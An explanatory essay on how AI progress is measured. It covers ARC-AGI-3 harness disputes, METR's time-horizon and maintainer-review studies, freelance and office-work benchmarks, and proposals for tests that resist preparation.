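The foundation originally wanted to test models with as little outside help as possible. In its early trials, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with a specially built harness mostly measure the skill of the people who built it.

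In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness was not neutral either, because it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. When the record became too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

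OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised a long history instead of cutting it off, which is called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. The public games are easier, so the 38.3% is not directly comparable with official scores such as Opus 5's 30.2%.

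Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general-purpose settings acceptable if the company did not develop them for this test and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that results are harder to compare when companies use different settings, but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

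Astra's results support OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, the score rose with reasoning effort, from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning preserved, the model scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. Extra reasoning apparently helped mainly because the model kept having to repeat earlier work. The games were private, so knowledge of the public ones cannot explain the difference between the harnesses.

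#### Systems that scored 100% on the public games

In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, AVO, scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games using Claude Opus 5, which NVIDIA says scores about 30% by itself. AVO gives the model lasting memory, tools and a supervisor that intervenes when progress stalls. NVIDIA first built AVO to speed up programs for graphics processors, and says it changed only the tools and the scoring for ARC-AGI-3. This makes AVO more general than a harness built for the games.

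AVO's 100% on the public games is still weak evidence of how it would do on new ones, because its makers could study the public games. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. NVIDIA's comparison may also exaggerate the system's contribution, because its 30% baseline may come from the harder private games. The baseline closely matches Opus 5's official score, which was measured on those games.

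A harness called Schema raises similar doubts. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model or more reasoning to rerun games that had scored below 80%, and kept the better result. The results show that the models can solve these games with suitable help, but a player who meets a game for the first time does not get another try.

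Harnesses built for the games can nevertheless work on games their makers have not seen. In June 2026, Tufa Labs led the contest, which uses hidden games, with a small open model that played by writing and running code. ARC Prize describes this approach as similar to the Duke harness. Such harnesses therefore seem less limited than the foundation's early trials suggested. Building one is still a way of preparing for the test, because the designers knew what sort of game it would play.

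#### What each harness measures

Preserving a model's reasoning is better described as removing a handicap than as preparation. It adds no information about the games, and customers have the same feature when they use the model for other work, so the 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do.

The standard harness remains useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it also measures how well they take notes, since notes are all they can keep. The choice of harness affects the ranking as well as the scores. In December, Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. With a provider's harness, Astra had the only perfect score.

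Constantin (2026) takes the opposite view from OpenAI, but its title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness accounts for 37 points of the 99.9%. On the standard harness, the best score by an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. A change of harness cannot explain that gain, so it came from the model, although the model's training could have included many similar games. ARC Prize counts such practice as overfitting but cannot inspect what developers train on.

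### Two accounts of what the tests showed

ARC Prize sees each beaten test as a sign that AI systems had gained a new ability. On ARC-AGI-1, models that answered without first reasoning scored near the bottom however large they became, and scores jumped with o3. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, even the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without reasoning first. This is good evidence that the test measured something that extra training text alone did not provide. ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-2 then tracked the improvement in reasoning that made coding agents useful.

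Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-3's organisers see the abilities its games are meant to test, including planning, memory and exploration, in OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and in Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The comparison makes it implausible that the leading models are good only at puzzles, but it does not show that the games measure what made the proofs possible, since developers also train these models intensively on mathematics.

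Critics doubt that the puzzles are as open-ended as they look. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written after o3's result, argues that each ARC-AGI task has a single correct answer, which the solver reaches by finding the simplest rule that fits. Many problems outside the test have several acceptable solutions or no clear way to recognise one. A system could become very good at finding short rules for grids and still do poorly on such problems.

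Small models trained for the puzzles partly support this objection. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%, though on a different set of tasks. Another model, with only 7 million parameters, had reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Neither small model could hold a conversation or write software, so a moderate score does not require broad ability. Chollet's supporters can reply that the test should reward learning a new rule from a few examples with so little prior knowledge.

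Vahdati and colleagues examined 82 approaches and found that scores typically dropped by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They attribute the drop to a basic weakness in combining several rules. But ARC Prize had designed the second test to be difficult for the systems of the time, so a drop was likely whatever the cause. Vahdati and colleagues also say nobody can tell whether larger models' gains within each version come from better reasoning or from contamination and tuning for the benchmark.

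They also argued that models were closing the gap only by spending far more on computing. That no longer holds, since four teams passed 85% on modest hardware in the December contest. The contest does not settle whether the test resists preparation, because the contestants built their systems for these puzzles. Some of the rise from 24.03% to 91.25% must also come from better open models, and the final scores alone are not enough to separate this from the contestants' own work.

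The two accounts are partly compatible. ARC Prize accepts that developers' models have had dense practice on its first two tests, and the critics need not deny that reasoning models were a real advance. The strongest evidence for that advance is o3's jump in score, which came after years in which larger models had barely improved. The later climb towards 100% is harder to interpret, because by then developers had strong reason to train their models on practice tasks and could easily generate them.

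### How long each test lasted

A rough comparison is the time from publication to the first score of about 85%.

| Test | Published | First score of about 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2011 | November 2019 | about 8 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024, o3 with high computing | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | by February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think (84.6%) | about 11 months |
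| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra with its provider's harness | 5 months |

With the standard harness, no model had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-3 after eight months, although Fable 5.2 was close.

The shrinking times do not mean the designs got worse. ARC-AGI-3 has the strongest defences of the four tests and was beaten fastest, but it was also used to test much better models, and more people were trying to beat it. The first ARC contest drew 913 teams and offered $20,000, while the 2026 contests drew 8,466 teams and offered $2 million. Five years of low scores on ARC-AGI-1 may partly reflect how few people were working on it.

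Both long-lasting tests were beaten soon after a new method arrived. Pretrained language models raised the Winograd record by more than 30 points between 2018 and the end of 2019, and reasoning models did much the same for ARC-AGI-1 within months. The tests' designs had kept out the methods known when the questions were written, but a designer has no obvious way to keep out methods that nobody has invented yet.

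ARC Prize no longer expects a single test to last. It is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027, to test whether models can come up with new ideas. ARC Prize says that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. On that view, the important question each time a test is beaten is how hard it is to devise the next one. The answer depends on the designers' ingenuity as well as on the models, because designers may fail to think of a suitable task even if one exists.

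## Do higher scores show up in real work?

ARC Prize judges progress by how hard it is to devise the next test. Another way is to look at what happens when people use the models. Psychologists use the term criterion validity for how closely a test score agrees with an outcome outside the test. A university can check its entrance exam by comparing students' exam marks with the grades they later earn. If the two are unrelated, the exam has failed, however well designed its questions are. For AI, the outcome might be whether a client would accept the work or whether a project finishes sooner.

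Performance in real work is the strongest check on what a score means, because measuring it requires neither a definition of intelligence nor access to a developer's training data. If scores rose only because developers prepared models for tests, higher-scoring models should not be much more useful than earlier ones.

Such checks are rare because they take people's time. A computer can mark hundreds of programming tasks, but METR needed four software maintainers to review 296 patches by hand. By the time it published the results, the newest model in the study was more than five months old. Competent people also disagree about what counts as good work. The same maintainers rejected about a third of a set of human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

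### How METR turns success rates into hours

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed METR's time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The measure still depends on a fixed set of automatically marked tasks, but it converts the results into hours of skilled human work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task with generally the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as a 4-hour task, because the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8 is 4. A model makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

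chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × log₂(H ÷ t)))

where t is the task's human time, H is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose the best fit for a model is H = 4 hours and b = 0.7.

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
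| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

METR reports a 50% time horizon of four hours for this model, but an 80% time horizon of only one hour. Someone who needs the work to be right four times out of five would need to limit it to tasks of about an hour or less.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

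### The figures for November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

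The full title of the November update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had already had trouble measuring them with its previous set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A few weeks later, it measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Although time horizons have no upper limit, the tasks used to measure them can saturate like any other benchmark.

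Longer tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two people attempt each one would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

The growth rate of time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking failed human attempts into account, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 27-hour horizon into one of about 12 or 62 hours. The growth rate does depend on the choice of tasks.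 When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder from one starting point than from another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may have come from models passing through this easier range. This can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the leading models were already past that range.

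### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In METR's merge study, maintainers would have accepted only about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which gives an idea of how much this matters.

The four maintainers, who came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed patches by five models for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, and they accepted about 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure to allow for the maintainers' strictness. For example, a model whose patches they would accept on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

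After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than with automatic marking. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

METR does not conclude that the models couldn't do acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The study shows that a model scoring 60% on the benchmark could not necessarily resolve 60% of real problems without further help.

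The maintainers' acceptance rate and the automatic score both rose over time, but the study has too little data to establish that the gap between them was widening. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

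Automatic marking also missed some progress. In the reviewed sample, Claude Opus 4 produced 60 patches that passed the tests and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 63. METR found that Sonnet 4.5 had mainly become better at writing code of acceptable quality, a difference a customer could have noticed.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

A patch can be good without saving anyone time, since a person has to explain the task and check the result. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affected the time developers spent on tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

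| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But both findings can be true. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and a model produces a usable solution in half of its attempts. When it fails, the developer still has to spend the hour, so using the model saves time on average only if instructing it and checking its work take less than 30 minutes. If maintainers would accept only half of the solutions that seem to work, the limit drops to 15 minutes. These developers also knew their projects extremely well, which made it hard for a model to help them.

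METR started a larger follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, it estimated that developers from the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

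METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably understated the benefit. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

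### What AI companies see in their own work

AI companies can observe their models on tasks that weren't designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

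These data suggest a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most, far below the 27 hours METR found on its checkable tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even larger at 80% reliability. A projection from benchmark scores gives the leading models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times that on Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the benchmark projection and the internal results are for the same models.

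Naam's benchmark figures are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct measurements by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. If a fifth of requests lacked needed information that no one could work out, a perfect system would succeed on only 80%, and its 80% horizon could be almost any length. The comparison at 50% is less affected by this and still shows a large gap.

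The internal figures are still good evidence that progress extends beyond benchmarks. The success rate doubled in seven months, which is a substantial gain, and OpenAI's staff chose the tasks because they wanted the work done. However, those staff work in AI research, the field whose tasks developers understand best.

### Freelance projects and the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a collaboration between the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a mean of about 29 hours and a median of 11.5.

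An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score is the share of projects that meet this standard. No automatic grader could make this judgment, because two good animations of the same product may have almost nothing in common.

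In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Agents delivered corrupted files, videos that ended early, and work that looked amateurish. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, which would be about 99 of 240 projects. Anthropic's table lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

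Scores on the index are therefore rising much as they did on the other benchmarks. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, going from 2.5% to 21% takes about 2.3 units of capability, and going from 21% to 41.3% takes about 1. The recent doubling may therefore be a smaller gain than the earlier rise, even though it looks larger. If models kept gaining 3.3 units a year, they would reach 90% in about nine months. Scores could level off before then, because even a second competent freelancer would not match the first on every project.

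Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the higher scores, because the index's makers keep nearly all of its projects private. Practice on similar work is a more plausible explanation, because developers spend heavily on tasks that recreate professional jobs. That practice would still help clients with similar projects, but it would make the score a poorer guide to work the index leaves out.

The index excludes projects that required conversation with the client, and its evaluators don't have to pay for the work they accept. So a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI could take over 41.3% of freelance work, even on the site that supplied the projects.

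### GDPval and the choice of tasks

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses a similar comparison for more conventional office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and others in the same occupation compare the finished work without knowing which came from a model. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties.

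When the test launched, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Within six months of the test's release, models had passed the 80% line that Deveci and Ataman used. The Remote Labor Index also compares AI with professionals, but its best models still scored far lower in November 2026.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Many of the freelance projects are longer and involve video, sound or 3D design. A model that matches professionals on one set of realistic tasks may therefore not match them on another.

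GDPval also gives the model everything it needs at the start and requires one finished product. In most jobs, people have to find out what others want and revise their work when someone objects. METR suspects that the lesson of its merge study also applies to GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the test.

### Problems without an answer key

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The AI-assisted proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis followed in the autumn. Results like these are strong evidence against the claim that gains only reflect preparation for tests, because there were no existing solutions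 for the models to memorise. But answers in mathematics can be checked, so developers can train models on huge numbers of exercises, and a system working on an open problem can discard failed attempts until one passes. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on its Navier–Stokes proof, according to Live Science. The public also rarely hears how many problems AI has tried and failed to solve.

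Models do worse on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measures showing faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to verify. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

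## Can a test measure partial progress without being climbed?

Checking AI against real work is slow and expensive, so anyone who wants to track its progress from month to month will probably keep relying on tests. To show progress, a test has to give a higher score to a system that is halfway to general intelligence than to one that has barely started. But once a result earns marks, developers can pursue it directly, perhaps with a method that leads no further. If the test gave marks only for full success, every system would score zero until one succeeded, and the test would provide no warning.

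The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks the problem may come from the nature of intelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Shieber attributed it to the design of contests.

### Why a half-built mind may lose to a simple program

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) concluded that testing for human-level AI may be fairly straightforward, for instance by seeing whether a robot can graduate from university. He called measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic".

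He had offered an explanation three years earlier in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011), which discusses possible intermediate tests, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house or learning any video game from experience. Some researchers thought each test captured the core of general intelligence, while others thought a narrow program could pass it. The only way to find out was for many people to try hard to pass the test over a long time.

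Goertzel and Wigmore start from the idea that general intelligence depends on several parts working together, such as different kinds of memory. Suppose it needs ten parts. A system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six might do hardly anything. They then assume that for any particular task, someone can build a much simpler program that outperforms the six-part system. They find this plausible because a part that must work with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. If they are right, narrow programs will win every test of partial progress, and a team on the right path will look worse than its rivals.

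To see how large the effect could be, suppose a system's score is the product of the quality of its ten parts. If every part is at 50% of the quality it needs, the score is 0.1%. At 80% the score is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. A narrow program that scored 40% would beat a general system whose parts were all at 90%.

Goertzel and Wigmore say they have proved nothing, and the later record is mixed. A hand-built search program did better than language models on the first ARC-AGI test for years, but pretrained models easily beat more specialised systems on GLUE and the Winograd sentences. A defender of their argument could reply that these models are very broad collections of narrow skills, not partly built general systems. That reply makes the argument almost impossible to check, because nobody can identify a partly built general system until someone finishes it.

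A better test comes from the comments on the post, where a reader suggested measuring progress with the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text. Goertzel replied that small gains would come from adjusting existing methods, that dramatic gains would be very hard, and that intermediate progress might not be feasible. A program that predicts the next word well needs less space to record it, so better prediction allows better compression. Language models have since become much better at predicting text, through many intermediate stages. This partial progress was informative, since Zhang and colleagues found that models that predict new text better also tend to score higher on other tests after equal preparation.

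### Shieber's springs

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) criticised the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate people in conversation. Shieber refereed the first contest, in Boston in 1991. No program of the time could have passed a full Turing test, so the organisers limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". The best entry won $1,500 regardless of its quality.

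Joseph Weintraub won with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation". The program often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns changed, and any nonsense this produced could pass for whimsy. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person, while three took a human Shakespeare expert for a computer. Weintraub won again the next year with the same strategy.

Shieber compares the contest to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year for the greatest height. Someone wins the first contest with springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, so everyone builds bigger springs instead of trying to invent the airfoil. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress. Meanwhile, people studying anatomy and the flight of birds have learned things that will eventually help someone fly, but none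 of it improves the contest results.

A real flight prize worked better. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered flight around a half-mile figure-eight course, and the Gossamer Condor won it in 1977. Shieber attributes the prize's success to a clear purpose and a task just beyond existing technology.

He also gave an example from AI research, a series of US government-sponsored conferences that tested language-processing systems. Entrants increasingly used simple methods such as spotting keywords, because these worked well on the restricted task. He concluded that any test based on behaviour would be "either too hard for a prize or too rewarding of incidentals". He proposed instead that experts reward important discoveries, much as the Nobel committees do. This would avoid rewarding tricks like the springs, but it would not provide an objective score.

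The committee could have exposed the springs more easily if it had also measured time in the air or distance travelled. Shortcuts often fail when the task changes slightly, which is one reason to test several related tasks.

#### Principles for a better prize

Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* summarises five principles for prizes that Shieber proposed in 2016. The last column applies them to the Loebner Prize.

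| Principle | What it requires | Effect on a contest like the Loebner Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional awards | Organisers pay only when an entry deserves it | No guaranteed annual winner |
| Flexibility | Judges apply the spirit of the rules | Judges could reject a loophole such as "whimsy" |
| Transparency | The public can inspect and repeat the results | Outsiders could see how a program won |
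| An absolute standard | Being the best entrant is not enough | The 1991 prize would probably have gone unclaimed |
| A reasonable goal | The task is beyond current technology, but not impossibly far | The full Turing test would have been too hard |

Shieber also asks for "headroom", meaning a required score high enough that reaching it indicates human-level performance. A speech recogniser can score within a few points of people on a test and still fail on speech in other settings.

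Under these principles, easy partial success is discouraged because it earns no reward, so a single prize still doesn't measure progress before someone wins. A series of prizes with increasingly difficult goals would measure it, but the series would be a staircase by design. Shieber told Science (2015) that the goals should be qualitatively beyond current AI, though not as remote as space flight was in da Vinci's time. Goals in that range are hard to find when models improve quickly. According to Cohn, Shieber concluded that no prize for general AI could satisfy all five principles in the short term.

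### Making preparation more expensive than ability

Pursuing marks is a problem only if the easiest way to earn them doesn't improve general ability. Suppose preparing a model for one type of task costs $10 million, and general improvements that help equally with every type cost $200 million. Preparing for a test that covers three types costs $30 million, which is cheaper than the general improvements, but if the test covers fifty types, preparation costs $500 million and the general improvements are cheaper.

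*I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) proposes a broad test modelled on the decathlon, with about twenty events, including planning, translation and understanding video. A specialist program can win an event, but the total score matters most. Each event has four levels based on results from large numbers of people, plus a fifth for superhuman performance.

A developer could still combine twenty narrow programs with a switch that selects the right one for each event. To prevent this, Adams and colleagues want each event to test a few abilities together. Twenty abilities form 190 pairs, so writing a separate program for every combination would take much more work.

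But combining abilities makes a low score harder to interpret. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, wrote in a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's post that planning draws on several mental processes. When a patient plans badly after a brain injury, a planning test alone does not show which process is damaged. Simpler tasks would help identify it, but they are also the ones narrow programs are most likely to solve. Test makers therefore have to give up diagnostic detail to make a test harder to prepare for.

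They also have to decide how much each event counts. Suppose one model scores 90 on language and 30 on planning, while another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the first model leads by 60 to 55. If planning counts double, the second leads by about 57 to 50. Goertzel raised this objection when others suggested combining many tests, and broadening the test does not resolve it.

Adams and colleagues want computers to generate the questions so that developers cannot memorise them. But they also want researchers to be able to replay the tests and search for solutions on a massive scale. Developers could use the same generator to produce unlimited practice questions. Keeping the generator private would help, although developers could still build an imitation once they knew the type of question.

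If a test covered most of what people want from AI, a developer who prepared for all of it would have built something very useful. The score would still be weak evidence about tasks outside the test. This limitation matters most to people forecasting what AI will do next.

### Hidden tests that developers face once

Developers cannot prepare for a task they do not know about. In the General Video Game Playing Competition, which Cohn describes, programs must play ten new games known only to the organisers. Even there, entrants know they will face video games, so a stricter test would also hide the type of task.

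Limiting the number of attempts matters because luck alone can raise the best of many scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a private test of 100 questions, and each version has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the versions' results are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average, even though no version is better than the others. Allowing only one attempt removes this advantage, but a single technical fault can ruin an honest developer's result.

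A hidden test can give fair partial credit only until developers learn what it contains. Organisers could write fifty types of task, use five in each round and then retire those five, so developers would have to prepare for all fifty. With a round every two months, the fifty types would last twenty months.

Replacing the tasks also makes results harder to compare over time. Organisers would need to run some older models on each new set, because Ho and colleagues' method requires overlapping scores to join benchmarks. They would also need to vary the question format. Otherwise a model might do badly because it did not know how to give a valid answer, as happened with some of the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on MMLU.

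### Scoring how a system learns

Richard Loosemore, another commenter on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, suggested judging a system by how it acquires a skill. If a robot could make coffee, he would want to see a history of the same system learning skills up to that point. Goertzel replied that developers could fake such a history by programming in the finished skill and having the system reveal it gradually.

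The same problem affects any score based on improvement. Suppose one model solves 80% of a set of problems immediately, while another solves 20% at first and 80% after ten examples. Scoring the gain would put the second model 60 points ahead even though it ends up no better, so a developer could raise its model's score by making it do worse at the start.

Testers can avoid this by inventing rules that no system could already know and counting how much experience each system needs to master them. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar by counting actions in new games. Developers can still train models on thousands of other invented games, so scoring learning does not fully solve the problem.

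But this kind of practice may be less of a problem than practising a single game, because a model that has practised learning many games may have become better at learning. To find out, testers would need tasks with a different structure, such as learning an invented language or an unfamiliar accounting system. If the model also learned those faster, the practice would have produced a more general ability, rather than just skill at learning one kind of game.

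### Calibrating tests on people

Comparing models with a large sample of people would make partial scores easier to interpret. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory, attention and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

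AI systems and a demographically representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school would do the same private tasks for each faculty, with the same instructions and tools. A profile would then show what percentage of people each system outperformed on each faculty. If a system scored above the human median on nine faculties and below it on the tenth, the profile would show that weakness, which an average might hide.

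A percentile is easier to interpret than a raw score, and a full distribution is more informative than a single "human score". ARC Prize reported a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2, for example, but people averaged 60%. However, equal differences in percentile do not represent equal differences in ability, and percentiles stop being useful near the top. In a sample of 1,000 adults, the 99th percentile depends on the ten best people, and a percentile cannot show how far a system is beyond all of them. Testing enough people on long tasks would also be expensive.

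Calibration also assumes that a test measures the same thing in machines as in people. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but Goertzel pointed out in 2011 that the programs that solved analogies reasonably well did not. Modern models' scores on unlike tests do tend to rise together. But some tasks that are easy for people can still be hard for these models, so the same percentile may predict different things for a person and a model.

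Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human thinking may not apply to machines, and that machines probably have abilities people lack. Researchers can check, one test at a time, whether a score means the same thing for people and models. For example, they could give both groups a memory test, then see whether it predicts success equally well in each group on work that depends on memory. If it does not, a model's percentile among people is a poor guide to what the model can do.

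In this proposal, keeping the tasks private and varying their format makes the test harder to prepare for. Human calibration does not add to this difficulty, because developers can train a model to move from the 40th percentile to the 90th just as they can raise any other score.

### What a resistant test would need

A test could also count achievements that have no fixed ceiling, such as solutions to open mathematical problems. Each problem is either solved or not, but the number and difficulty of the problems solved would show partial progress. Preparing for such a test does little harm because a correct proof is valuable however a system finds it. However, nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is, and a problem no longer tests discovery once someone publishes the solution.

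These are the main properties that would make a test harder to climb without gaining general ability.

| Property | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks new to the system | Memorising answers or practising the task type | Makers need a steady supply of new kinds of task |
| Breadth, with abilities combined | Training for a few separate skills | Failures are harder to diagnose, and the weights are debatable |
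| Few attempts | Selecting a lucky result or tuning to the hidden answers | One fault can spoil a fair result |
| A score based on learning | Relying on skills acquired before the test | Developers can practise learning or hide what a system already knows |
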